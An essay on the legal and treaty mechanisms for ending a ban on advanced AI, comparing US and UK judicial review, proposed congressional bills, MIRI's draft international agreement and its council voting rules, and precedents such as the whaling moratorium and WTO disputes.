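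Courts can still hear constitutional claims when a statute limits or bars review of the decision itself. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had dismissed a man after he disclosed that he was gay. He could not get ordinary review because the statute left dismissals to the agency's director, but the Supreme Court let him bring his constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly ruled them out. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the President had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a naval site in Oregon, under a statute that barred courts from reviewing his decision. The D.C. Circuit held that the company was still entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. A developer could ask for the same if it persuaded the court that it had lost property, though the fairer hearing might not change the decision.

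A challenger can also claim that an official exceeded the powers granted by statute. This claim succeeded in *Dart v. United States* (1988). The law allowed the commerce secretary to affirm, modify or vacate an administrative judge's ruling in an export case, but his department reversed one and imposed a penalty. The D.C. Circuit set the penalty aside.

Such claims rarely succeed, however, and in 2025 the Supreme Court described them as "essentially a Hail Mary pass". In 2020 Commerce put a Chinese textile company, Changji Esquel, on its list of restricted foreign firms over alleged forced labour. Esquel argued that the Export Control Reform Act did not allow listings for human rights reasons. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022) the D.C. Circuit declined to lift the restriction, because a challenger has to show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific,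 clear and mandatory prohibition.

This test would have made the one known challenge to the June letter hard to win. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Under ordinary review, a judge would decide whether access to a model is an export and might well accept the arguments in Harvard Law Review. Under the *Esquel* test, Commerce could still win if it had misread "export", as long as it was not plainly wrong.

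Legion might have done better with the argument about interagency review. The Act's section on interim controls applies to technology that the government has identified as essential to national security through a required interagency process. Kessler's testimony that there was no interagency review is therefore awkward for Commerce, although the department could answer that he meant approval of the letter, and that an earlier process had already covered AI. In any case, Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and courts normally dismiss a request to annul an order that no longer exists. Legion could argue that the dispute might recur, since Lutnick had reserved the power to reimpose the controls.

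The exemption almost completely bars challenges from anyone who thinks a control ended too soon. A restricted developer can at least argue that it has lost property or speech, but the safety charity in the running example has lost neither. The charity could point to a clear and mandatory prohibition on lifting only if Congress had written one. If a future AI ban rested on the Export Control Reform Act, Commerce could therefore end it for Class A on day 0 without giving reasons, and the charity would probably have no claim.

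### Ending a ban by statute

The data center bill, S. 4214, leaves the decision to end its moratorium to Congress. Several of its conditions for resuming construction have nothing to do with dangerous AI. New laws would have to ensure that AI's economic gains benefit workers, that new data centers do not raise electricity bills, and that nearby communities can reject them. One of the laws must also expressly end the moratorium, so a judge would only have to check whether Congress had passed it. Without that requirement, a developer could start building and argue in court that Congress had met the conditions, and a judge would have to decide whether some tax law really shared AI's wealth with the public.

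That is clear, but it favours keeping the ban. A law ending the moratorium needs majorities in both chambers and the President's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Under the Senate's present rules, 41 of its 100 members can usually block a bill before it reaches a final vote. So a minority could preserve the moratorium even after most of Congress and most voters had changed their minds, and nobody can sue Congress for failing to pass a law. The bill would also do little to inform the decision. It requires quarterly reports on the data centers' water use, noise, wages and subsidies, among other things, but none on what the AI systems in them can do.

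S. 4214 also contains an export ban that might outlast its moratorium. The bill would forbid exports of chips for AI data centers to any country without laws comparable to those it would require Congress to pass. A law ending the moratorium would end the export ban only if it included a provision to do so. In the meantime, an official would have to decide which foreign laws are comparable, so even this bill leaves some decisions about lifting restrictions to the executive.

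The Sanders–Casar bill treats superintelligence and advanced AI differently. The ban on superintelligence is permanent, which in practice means until Congress repeals it. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus opposes the bill largely because of this permanence. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, and wants an AI agency, but objects to a permanent ban by one country alone.

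According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause on advanced AI would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. The pause could not end until a new regulator, the Department of Artificial Intelligence, was fully staffed and had its rules in place. A company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The one-page summary from Sanders and Casar does not mention appeals or judicial review, so the ordinary rules on agency action would apply unless the Act itself provides otherwise.

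It is less clear how anyone would challenge the end of the pause. "Fully staffed" is an odd test for ending a safety measure, because it measures the department's recruitment rather than anything about AI. If the pause ended automatically, there might be no order to contest, and a developer who wrongly believed it had ended would risk up to 20 years in prison. A president who wanted to keep the pause could leave senior posts empty, and no court would order him to nominate anyone. A president who wanted to end it could fill the posts quickly and issue weak rules. Roll Call reported that President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", so the second possibility is real.

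Congress could respond to weak rules without going to court. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, it can cancel a new agency rule by simple majorities in both chambers, without the usual 60 votes in the Senate, if it acts within a limited period. The President can veto the cancellation, so the procedure is most useful just after a change of government. Once a rule is cancelled, the agency may not issue a substantially similar one unless Congress passes a law allowing it.

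A ban that Congress passes still depends on the president to enforce it. A 2024 statute required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market from January 19, 2025. It allowed one extension of up to 90 days. On his first day in office, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and he renewed the order several times, far beyond 90 days. Congress did not repeal the law, but the app stayed available for the rest of the year.

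### The British draft

MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports that ControlAI published the British bill on September 7, the day before Sobel was due to present it. The May 2026 draft gives most of the power to the Home Secretary and a supporting role to Parliament. The draft has no exit clause, so only another Act of Parliament could end the ban on superintelligence.

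The Home Secretary could also stop particular activities. To issue a suspension notice, the Home Secretary must reasonably believe that someone has broken or is likely to break the law, and that continuing the activity creates a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction without an actual or likely breach, if they reasonably believe that a system's dangerous skills are approaching a level that threatens national security and that the direction is necessary. Before renewing the direction for up to another six months, they must review the evidence and give Parliament a statement of reasons. The draft sets no time limit on a suspension notice, so a notice could last longer than a direction despite having fewer safeguards.

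With no appeal available, a developer would have to rely on judicial review. ControlAI's draft does not exclude judicial review, and some of its provisions would make it easier. The Home Secretary would have to state the grounds for a suspension notice, and both the grounds and the evidence for an emergency direction. Before giving or renewing a direction, the Home Secretary would have to consider whether a less restrictive measure would be enough. A developer could argue that the minister had ignored an obvious alternative, much as the insurers did in the seat belt case. The developer could also challenge each renewal, because it is a new decision.

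The charity gets much less, because renewing a direction requires a review and a statement to Parliament, but letting it lapse requires neither. The restriction could therefore end without anyone recording a reason, although the wider criminal offences would still apply.

### Challenging the statute itself

An American court can judge a statute only against the Constitution, and ordinary economic laws pass that test easily. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court said that such a law stands if anyone can think of a rational reason for it, even one unsupported by evidence. The possibility that AI systems are dangerous would therefore be enough to uphold a ban, and the possibility that they could cure diseases would be enough to uphold its repeal.

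A developer has a better chance if judges treat the ban as a restriction on speech, but it could still lose. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court assumed that free-speech law applied to the statute and still upheld it unanimously, largely because of the government's national security concerns about China's access to users' data.

Owners of land meant for data centers could claim compensation for a taking. The closest precedent is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), which concerned a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe. The Supreme Court held that a temporary moratorium is not automatically a taking, though it said that one lasting more than a year might deserve special skepticism. A successful claim would get the owners compensation but leave the moratorium in place.

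The charity would have practically no constitutional claim against a repeal. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) the Court held that the Constitution generally does not oblige the government to protect people from harm by private parties, even when officials know of the danger. Social workers in that case had received repeated warnings about a father who then beat his son so badly that the boy suffered permanent brain damage. Since the Court found no duty to protect the boy, it is unlikely to find a duty to keep AI illegal.

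In Britain, the Human Rights Act 1998 allows courts to declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. The Act stays in force, and Parliament decides whether to change it, which it often does. In 2004 the Law Lords declared that detaining foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial was incompatible, and Parliament replaced the power the next year.

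Opponents of the ban on hunting with dogs challenged it in court twice and lost both times. In 2005 they argued that the Hunting Act was not valid law because the House of Commons had passed it without the consent of the Lords. In 2007 they argued that it violated their rights, including their property rights. A developer who challenged an AI ban as a violation of its property rights would probably lose too, since Parliament would be guarding against a much larger risk.

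The charity is in a better position in Britain than in America, at least in principle. The European Court of Human Rights has held that governments must take reasonable steps to protect life from dangerous activities, including private ones. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), it found a violation because the authorities had known of the danger and done too little before a methane explosion at a rubbish tip near Istanbul killed 39 people. Repealing the AI ban without replacing it might be open to a similar claim. But the Turkish authorities had an expert report describing the hazard before the explosion, whereas experts might well disagree about Class A.

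### Does urgency justify lifting a ban without review?

The case for letting a minister act alone is convincing when the minister is imposing a restriction. If Lutnick was right about Fable 5, attackers would have had another day with the model for each day of legal argument. If he was wrong, Anthropic and its customers lost 18 days of use. Courts can end a mistaken restriction afterwards if Congress lets them hear a challenge.

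Lifting a ban is different, because the ban keeps people safe from the forbidden systems while the court deliberates. What the delay costs is the benefit of those systems for the length of the review, if they are in fact safe. Call this loss *D*ₜ. As before, *p* is the probability that the class is dangerous and *L* the loss if it is dangerous and the ban ends. Let *c* be the chance that a review would catch the mistake. Leaving aside the possibility that judges wrongly block a safe class, waiting for the review has the lower expected loss when

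*cpL* > (1 − *p*)*D*ₜ.

Suppose the chance of danger is 1 percent and judges assess AI so poorly that they would catch only one mistake in ten. Waiting is still better if *L* is more than 990 times *D*ₜ. A class of systems that might kill millions of people would easily meet that condition if the review took a few months. Fable 5 might not have met it, since the fear was of cyberattacks and customers all over the world had lost a product. The argument that judges lack expertise is therefore weaker when the possible accident is worse, although politicians usually present it the other way round.

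Some decisions to lift a ban are urgent. The exemption of June 26 let organisations that defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5, and a delay could have left them less protected against attack. A minister might also need a forbidden system during an epidemic. These are good reasons for a quick exemption for named users, which the minister can cancel if something goes wrong, but they don't justify ending the whole ban as quickly. Commerce could threaten to reimpose its controls because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled and could switch them off again. But if a developer publishes a model's weights after a ban ends, no minister can get the copies back.

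A race with another country is harder to deal with. If a rival state is about to build Class A systems anyway, a minister may say that a court case will give that state the lead. The claim could be true, and the evidence for it would probably be secret. But ministers could make the same claim in almost any year, and those who want the ban to end have a motive to believe it. A court can still ask whether the statute allows the minister to consider the race, without deciding who is winning it.

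Accountability to voters also works better for imposing restrictions than for lifting them. Companies and customers notice at once when a minister forbids a product, and they can complain, lobby and vote. If a minister ends a ban too soon, voters may learn of the mistake only when an accident happens. By then removing the minister does not help, and in the worst case there is no next election. Lord Hoffmann's argument supports letting elected politicians choose how much risk to run, but it is a poor reason to excuse them from showing beforehand that they have read the test results correctly.

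The British draft already makes one measure easier to impose than to remove. The Home Secretary can place a supplier of computing power on a register of regulated companies without a vote, but needs Parliament's approval to take one off. The draft does not apply this principle to the more important rules on how developers must train AI. The Home Secretary could relax those by giving Parliament a statement of the evidence that the remaining precautions are adequate, then making regulations that take effect unless Parliament objects.

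## The case for leaving the last word to a treaty's own council

Ministers and legislatures answer only to their own voters, but an accident with a banned AI system could also harm people in other countries. Some people therefore want the states that agreed to a ban to decide together when it ends, and to settle any dispute about that decision among themselves.

One reason is speed, since international court cases usually take years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft agreement. It has deadlines in hours and days, in the hope that a state that suspects another of building superintelligence will wait for the council's ruling before attacking the other's data centres.

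The council would also have the evidence. Under the draft, a technical body passes everything it learns from inspections, chip registers and training reports to the United States and China. A judge would have to ask those governments for the same material, and they might well refuse, since some of it would come from their intelligence agencies.

Powerful states also dislike letting judges rule on their security. France stopped accepting the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand sued over its nuclear tests. The United States did the same in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued over American support for armed rebels. The People's Republic of China has never accepted it. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition, and allies don't normally ask a court when they may relax their defenses.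 A supporter of the ban should accept a treaty without judges if the alternative is no treaty.

### Two versions of one draft

MIRI's plan has changed considerably. In August 2025, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) described a central body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A similar version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers. The draft treaty has a council of 15 states. Five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a conference of all the treaty's members elects the other ten for two-year terms.

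The later version, from Scher and colleagues, drops the conference and starts with a council of the United States and China, which can admit other states. According to MIRI's summary, the council might never grow beyond those two. The drafters argue that the agreement is easier to adapt if fewer states have to approve a change, and that these two lead in AI.

Both versions forbid anyone to train an AI model with more than 10^24 computing operations. Many existing models are already over that limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computing, and MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 about 30 models had taken more than ten times as much. Both also have a Director-General, who runs the technical staff. The rules for changing or ending the ban differ:

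| Decision | Website version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Change a computing threshold | Majority of council members present and voting, on the Director-General's proposal | Technical body, unless the United States or China vetoes it |
| Make an exception for a safe use, such as medical technology | Two-thirds of the council, if the Director-General considers the use safe | Technical body, if the Director-General considers the use safe and neither country vetoes it |
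| Change a threshold in an emergency, for 30 days | Director-General | Director-General |
| Find that a state broke the agreement | Majority of the council | Both countries |
| Amend the agreement itself | Every member state, with no votes against | Both countries |

Neither version lets a court, tribunal or outside panel review any of these decisions. The website version allows an appeal only against delay. A government must report a medium-sized training run in advance, and the run is approved if the treaty's agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can extend that period as often as it likes, but the government may then complain to the Director-General or the council. In the later version, both American and Chinese inspectors must approve each such run in writing, and the article on training provides no appeal if they refuse.

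### Six votes to loosen, one to block

In the website version, the council can meet if ten states, two-thirds of its members, attend. If all ten vote, six can raise the threshold. None of the five permanent members has a veto, so the six could outvote the United States and China together. Abstentions normally don't count as votes, so if four of the ten abstained, four votes would be enough to raise it.

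Six votes would be enough to pass the proposal if only ten members attended and all of them voted. If all 15 members attended and voted, it would need eight, and a state that cared about the result would presumably turn up. But the draft allows only 24 hours to seek consensus before a vote, so some governments could miss it. The Director-General also has to make the proposal, which gives one official more power to stop a bad change than any single state has. The council appoints the Director-General and can dismiss them by a two-thirds vote.

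The council needs more votes to allow one safe use than to loosen the ban for everybody. An exception for Class A, the systems that run laboratory experiments, requires a two-thirds vote, which means ten votes if counted against the whole council or seven if counted at a meeting of ten. Raising the threshold enough to allow Class A could take only six votes, and would also allow every other kind of AI up to the new limit. This looks like an oversight. The drafters call their text illustrative and admit that they don't know international law well.

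An amendment is much harder to pass. A third of the member states must support considering it, and a single vote against then defeats it. If the council recommends the amendment, silence counts as consent, but any state can block it by objecting within 90 days. Suppose the treaty had 191 members, like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of objecting. The chance that the amendment would pass is 0.99^191, or about 15 percent.

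The website version therefore makes the ban almost impossible to end formally but fairly easy to strip of most of its effect. If six states raised the threshold a thousandfold, the article forbidding superintelligence would remain, but developers could build much of what it was meant to prevent. An objecting state could argue that so large a change alters the treaty's purpose and needs an amendment. Under domestic law, a court could rule on such a claim, but under the treaty the objector would have to take it to the council that had just voted for the change.

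The Director-General's emergency power is riskier still. It applies when "inaction poses a security risk", so a Director-General could use it to loosen the rules, although the drafters probably expected it to tighten them. A Director-General might loosen them if a state outside the treaty seemed close to superintelligence and members wanted a stronger system to defend themselves. A data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their rated speed would perform 10^25 operations in about 23 days, so someone could finish a training run ten times the normal limit before the council had to vote.

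### What two vetoes change

Scher and colleagues say their later version resists short-term pressure to relax the rules because both council members have to agree. That pressure could be strong. In his talk, Scher compared the AI industry with the market for CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The CFC market was worth about $10 billion when governments restricted it, while Nvidia alone had a stock market value of $4 trillion. These figures measure different things, but the owners of AI companies still have far more to gain from ending a ban than CFC makers did.

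A council of ten that needs six votes to lift the ban can be safer than a council of two in which each state has a veto. If each state has a 20 percent chance of wrongly voting to lift the ban, and the states judge independently, the council of two will make the mistake 4 percent of the time and the council of ten only 0.6 percent. If the chance of error is 40 percent, the two councils do about equally badly, at 16 or 17 percent, and above that the council of two is safer. But allies tend to vote together, so ten states may bring only two or three independent judgements. The better argument for two vetoes is that Washington and Beijing distrust each other, and each would examine the other's reasons for wanting to lift the ban.

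The two council members might also strike a bargain. Amendments take effect as soon as both agree, even if every other treaty member objects. A country such as India could send a recommendation, but the council "is not obligated to adopt" it. The two governments could therefore agree to end the ban worldwide, and either could keep it in place by refusing. A government whose companies had fallen behind would have an obvious reason to refuse, regardless of the safety evidence.

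The technical body can exempt a class of systems from the ban, and the exemption stands unless Washington or Beijing vetoes it. If both governments were distracted, part of the ban could end without either having voted for it.

A threshold can even become looser without any decision. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as researchers find better methods. If the draft's ban on such research failed completely, a model trained at the legal limit after four years would be about as capable as one trained with 81 times as much computing at the start. The real figure should be lower, because the ban would stop some of the research. The Director-General could lower the threshold for 30 days, but keeping it lower would need approval from both governments. Either government could therefore use the veto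 that prevents hasty relaxation to block the tightening needed to keep the ban as strict as it was at first.

### The accused on the council

The article on disputes lets any member state raise a concern about how the agreement is working or whether another state is obeying it. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If this doesn't settle the matter, the council decides. It can demand more monitoring, make a state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

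This article doesn't stop an accused state from voting on its own case. In the website version, that matters only in a close vote, since the accused has one vote in 15. In the later version, the council's only members are the United States and China, and a finding needs consensus, so either could veto a finding against itself. No other country could. MIRI describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator", which is hard to believe when one of its two members is the accused.

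Other treaties stop the accused from voting. The UN Charter requires a state that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on settling it peacefully, although not when the Council votes on sanctions or force. The drafters could easily add such a rule to the website version, but with a council of two it would leave the accuser as the only judge.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the article, gives its council a similar role in settling disputes but also lets the parties take a dispute to the International Court of Justice if they all agree. The drafters describe this option in their notes but left it out of the article. The United States and China would probably never have consented to a hearing, so the omission makes little difference to disputes between them, but it matters more for disputes between smaller states, which go to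 that court fairly often.

The article would also be an awkward way to contest a decision to lift the ban. Suppose the council has just permitted Class A, and the foreign state in the running example belongs to the treaty but has no seat on the council. That state can raise a concern about how the agreement is working, but the procedure is designed for complaints against another state, not against the council itself. If the council took up the complaint, the members who voted for Class A would be reviewing their own votes. The foreign state would also know less than they did, because the draft guarantees ordinary members at most a summary of the safety tests.

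The draft also gives frustrated states a more dangerous option, which it calls "Protective Actions". Any member may take them against someone who is trying to build superintelligence, on credible evidence and normally as a last resort. They range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. The state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the council afterwards reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly aimed. In the website version, eight votes out of 15 could condemn an American strike, but in the later version the United States would have to vote for the condemnation too.

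The council's permission for Class A should rule out such an attack. But the draft's first article would still forbid activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence, and a state that thought the council had made a terrible mistake could claim that training Class A systems was such an activity. The drafters concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. That is a reason to give dissenting states a hearing they consider fair, even if it takes longer than five days.

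### The missing exit plan

Some AI safety researchers object that the draft has no exit plan. They would rather let AI advance slowly under international supervision than stop it. The best-known such proposal is the AI Futures Project's Plan A. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, it would start with a crude emergency deal and build it into a lasting system. Its supporters want to speed up safety research by using the most capable AI systems that people can still control. They think MIRI's ban would slow the research that has to succeed before the ban can end. One supporter who had played through agreements of this sort in war games said they often broke down, which makes a long ban without a clear end look fragile.

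Defenders of the draft reply that it creates a council that can change the rules and judge a good case for safety when somebody produces one. They think people decades from now will know far better what to ask for. They also deny that MIRI wants to forbid superintelligence forever, and Scher and colleagues' sketch of how the agreement might unfold does end with countries building it safely. The critics answer that once the council starts approving stronger systems, the world is back in something like Plan A. This suggests the two camps disagree more about how much AI development to allow during a ban than about how the ban ends.

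Scher and colleagues do suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) that has solved problems successfully for years;
- an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems;
- a single, globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution.

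World leaders might add other conditions, such as a remedy for mass unemployment. But these suggestions are in the explanatory text, not in the articles that states would sign. The articles let the council revise the agreement "as necessary to ensure its purposes are achieved". A council could therefore lift the ban when none of the conditions are met, or keep it when all of them are, without breaking any rule. The defenders are right that nobody can write the technical tests today, but the drafters could still specify who must certify the evidence, how often the council must consider it, and what happens if the council doesn't. The draft requires only a conference every three years to review how the agreement is working.

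### The whaling moratorium

A review date does not guarantee action. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), the council of a 1946 treaty, set the catch limit for commercial whaling at zero from 1986. It promised to assess the effect of this limit on whale stocks by 1990 and then consider other limits. The limit is still zero forty years after it took effect.

According to the IWC's *The 'moratorium'*, members paused commercial whaling partly because the data on whale numbers were too uncertain for the method then in use, and partly because they disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. Better science could resolve the uncertainty about numbers but not the disagreement about whaling itself.

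The science did improve, although by 1990 researchers had assessed only some of the stocks. They also designed the Revised Management Procedure, which calculates a safe catch from population estimates and past catches, and sets it lower when the data are poor. When the commission declined to adopt the procedure in 1993, the chairman of its scientific committee resigned in protest. The commission accepted it the next year, and *Whales for missiles*, an article in the animal protection newspaper Animal People, predicted that the moratorium might have less than a year left.

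The commission then found that it had to finish work on several other issues before it could go further, including a system of inspectors and observers, according to the IWC's *Annual Report 1999* (1999). Members never agreed on such a system, and the commission has never used the procedure to set a commercial catch limit. A government that dislikes whaling could always find the inspection rules inadequate, and one that dislikes AI could do the same with safety tests.

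The voting rule made delay easy. A change to catch limits needs three-quarters of the votes cast. The moratorium passed in 1982 by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions, which was one vote more than it needed. Once it was in force, the same rule protected it, because nine votes out of 32 could block any attempt to lift it. Requiring a large majority makes any existing rule hard to change, so it favours caution only when the existing rule is the cautious one.

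Japan tried repeatedly to get round this. In 1994 it asked to let four coastal communities catch 50 minke whales and lost by 14 votes to 9, with 7 abstentions, according to the IWC. In the IWC's *Press Release* (2011), Japan was still describing hardship in those communities and its disappointment with talks on the commission's future. In 2018 it proposed allowing some commercial whaling again and making later changes easier to pass. The proposal got 27 votes for and 41 against, and needed 51 of the 68 to pass. Japan left the commission on June 30, 2019, and its whalers resumed commercial hunting in Japanese waters the next day. The government said it would calculate its catch limits with the commission's method.

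Japan had no court in which to challenge the commission's failure to lift the ban. The treaty contains no procedure for that, and the International Court of Justice's 2014 ruling on Japanese whaling was about research permits. Even a sympathetic judge would have had little to enforce, because the commission had promised only to "consider" other limits and could say it had done so.

People who fear that an AI ban would be lifted too early may be encouraged that the whaling commission, which had the last word, kept its ban for decades despite determined lobbying by a rich member. Some whale populations recovered well. But the commission also kept the ban after its own scientists had produced the method meant to make limited whaling safe. An AI council could do the same, since some of its members might care more about jobs or the balance of power than about whether the systems were safe.

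### Leaving the treaty

Under the whaling treaty, a government that objected to a new rule within 90 days was not bound by it, so Norway could resume commercial whaling in 1993 without leaving. Japan left after giving about six months' notice. Neither country did much damage to the treaty's aims. Japan's first commercial quota was 227 whales, and it stopped hunting in the Antarctic when it left.

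MIRI's draft has to be stricter, because one state building superintelligence would defeat its purpose. It gives states no right to opt out of individual rules. A state may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and nobody reviews that decision. But it must give 12 months' notice, and in that time hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. After it withdraws, the remaining members may still attack its data centres if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

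For a small country, these terms would make leaving pointless. A state that thinks the council lifted the ban too early also gains nothing by withdrawing, since it would lose its own chips and remain exposed to everyone else's. The terms are least convincing for the United States and China, the members most able to build the forbidden systems. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, noting that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger methods, such as locks that would disable new chips unless several states kept approving them, but leave these out of the draft. Without such locks, if either country withdrew and kept its chips, the other would have to let it go or attack a nuclear power.

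## The case for an independent international tribunal

With only the United States and China on MIRI's council, either could veto a finding against itself. Advocates of an independent tribunal object that nobody should judge their own case. A government that has just lifted its AI ban has promised voters the benefits and let its companies spend money, so it will tend to read doubtful test results in its own favour, even if it is honest.

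The country that lifts a ban may also keep much of the benefit while everyone shares the risk. Suppose, as in the earlier arithmetic, that wrongly lifting the ban would do the world 99 times as much harm as wrongly keeping it, so that the ban should end only if the chance of danger is below 1 percent. A country with 4 percent of the world's people might suffer 4 percent of the harm from an accident but collect half the benefit. If it ignored foreigners entirely, it would lift the ban whenever the chance of danger was below about 11 percent. Few governments are that selfish, but hardly any value a foreigner's life as much as a citizen's. Domestic judges can't do much about this, because they apply statutes written by their own country's legislature.

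### Courts, arbitrators and trade panels

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) is the main court of the United Nations. It decides disputes between states, but only if both have consented. Two states can agree to send it a single dispute, or join a treaty that lets it decide disputes about that treaty. A state can also accept its jurisdiction in advance over disputes with any other state that has done the same. Fewer than half of UN members have done so, and the United States and China have not. The foreign state in the running example could therefore sue either of them over Class A only if a treaty gave it that right.

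The UN General Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion without the consent of the states concerned. It did so on climate change, and in July 2025 the judges replied that states must act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. Such opinions are not binding, but asking for one would be the easiest way to find out what the judges think a state owes its neighbours before it lifts an AI ban.

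Arbitrators sit for one dispute, and the parties usually help to choose them. That would help in AI disputes, because the parties could pick people who understand the tests and hold security clearances, and let them hear evidence in private. A treaty can also make arbitration compulsory, as the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does for many disputes. The Philippines used that procedure to sue China over the South China Sea. China refused to take part, the arbitrators ruled largely for the Philippines in 2016, and China still rejects the ruling.

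Trade panels are the most accessible of these bodies, because a government accepts them when it joins the trade treaty. A panel at the World Trade Organization (WTO) normally has three members. Governments still use these panels. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records a new case in November. But the loser can stop a panel's ruling from taking effect by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges. The United States blocked the appointment of new judges for the hundredth time in September, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

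### Research permits for whaling

An AI ban will probably have exceptions, such as for safety research or medicine, and a government can quietly evade the ban by issuing permits under them. Australia accused Japan of doing this under the whaling treaty, which lets a government allow its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The moratorium on commercial whaling doesn't apply to that hunting. In 2005 Japan began a research programme in the Antarctic, JARPA II, with annual targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Australia sued in May 2010.

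Australia and Japan had both accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in advance, but Australia had excluded certain disputes linked to maritime boundaries. A defendant may rely on the other side's exclusions, and Japan argued that this one applied. According to the court's summary of the judgment, *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the judges unanimously disagreed because Japan claimed no rights of its own in those waters.

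The judges then asked whether the programme involved scientific research and whether its use of lethal methods was reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. Japan's own opinion couldn't settle this. But the judges declined to say whether whaling was acceptable, or whether the research was important or well designed. Officials could have other motives, as long as the research objectives alone justified the number of whales killed.

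Japan lost because of how it had designed and run its whaling programme, JARPA II. It had roughly doubled the minke target of its previous programme, although the two programmes' aims overlapped considerably, and it had started before a scientific committee finished reviewing the first one. The judges found no evidence that Japan had studied whether researchers could kill fewer whales and use other methods more. Japan never caught a humpback under the programme and took only 103 minke whales in the 2012–13 season, yet it kept the same targets while maintaining that the smaller catch could still give meaningful results. It had killed about 3,600 minke whales under the programme and could point to two peer-reviewed papers. The Court ordered Japan, by 12 votes to 4, to revoke the JARPA II permits and issue no more.

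A tribunal could apply the same test to a government that let its national laboratory train a forbidden system for "safety research". It could ask why the project needed a hundred times the legal amount of computing, whether the researchers had considered a smaller model, and what they had published. Judges could answer those questions without deciding how dangerous AI is. A decision to lift the whole ban on Class A is harder to review this way, because there may be no stated purpose to measure it against. The treaty would have to list conditions for lifting the ban.

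The judgment is less useful to a state that wants a ban to end, because the judges were only enforcing the limits of an exception. The ruling was also narrow in other ways. Payne (2014) pointed out in *Australia v. Japan* that the ruling did not affect Japan's hunt in the North Pacific or rule out new research permits. It also did not affect Norway and Iceland, which had opted out of the moratorium.

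### Paper mills on a shared river

If no AI treaty exists, or the state that lifts its ban has not joined one, an objector would have to rely on the general duty of states not to let activities on their territory seriously harm their neighbours. The ICJ applied a version of this duty in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010). Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina, and Argentina sued under a treaty on the use of the river.

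The judges found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform Argentina and negotiate before authorising the mills. They also said that general international law requires a state to assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that may do significant harm across a border. But Argentina hadn't proved that the one mill in operation was polluting the river unlawfully. The Court refused to order the mill's removal and instead gave Argentina a declaration that Uruguay had broken the rules on procedure.

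The foreign state could make the same complaint if another state lifted its ban on Class A without assessing the risk abroad or consulting anyone. It would have a reasonable argument, though a court would first have to extend a rule about pollution to software. Proving that Class A would cause serious harm would be much harder, and by the time there was proof, a ruling might be useless. A declaration like Argentina's would also leave the developers free to continue training.

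### The moratorium that Europe denied

The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between June 1999 and August 2003, although it had a procedure for deciding on applications. *European Communities* (Howse and Horn, 2009) describes the halt as a political decision to wait until governments had agreed on stricter rules and put them in place. No EU institution formally adopted it. When the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO, the EU (named in the case as the European Communities) "categorically denied" that a moratorium existed, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a history of the case from the US Trade Representative's office.

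The panel inferred the moratorium from how officials had behaved. According to a summary of the ruling by InforMEA, a UN-backed database of environmental law, five member states, the European Commission or both had prevented approvals by acting or failing to act. The panel then applied the WTO's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health, which requires governments to complete approval procedures without "undue delay". In 2006, three years after the case began, it found a breach and ruled that waiting for better legislation did not sufficiently excuse the delay.

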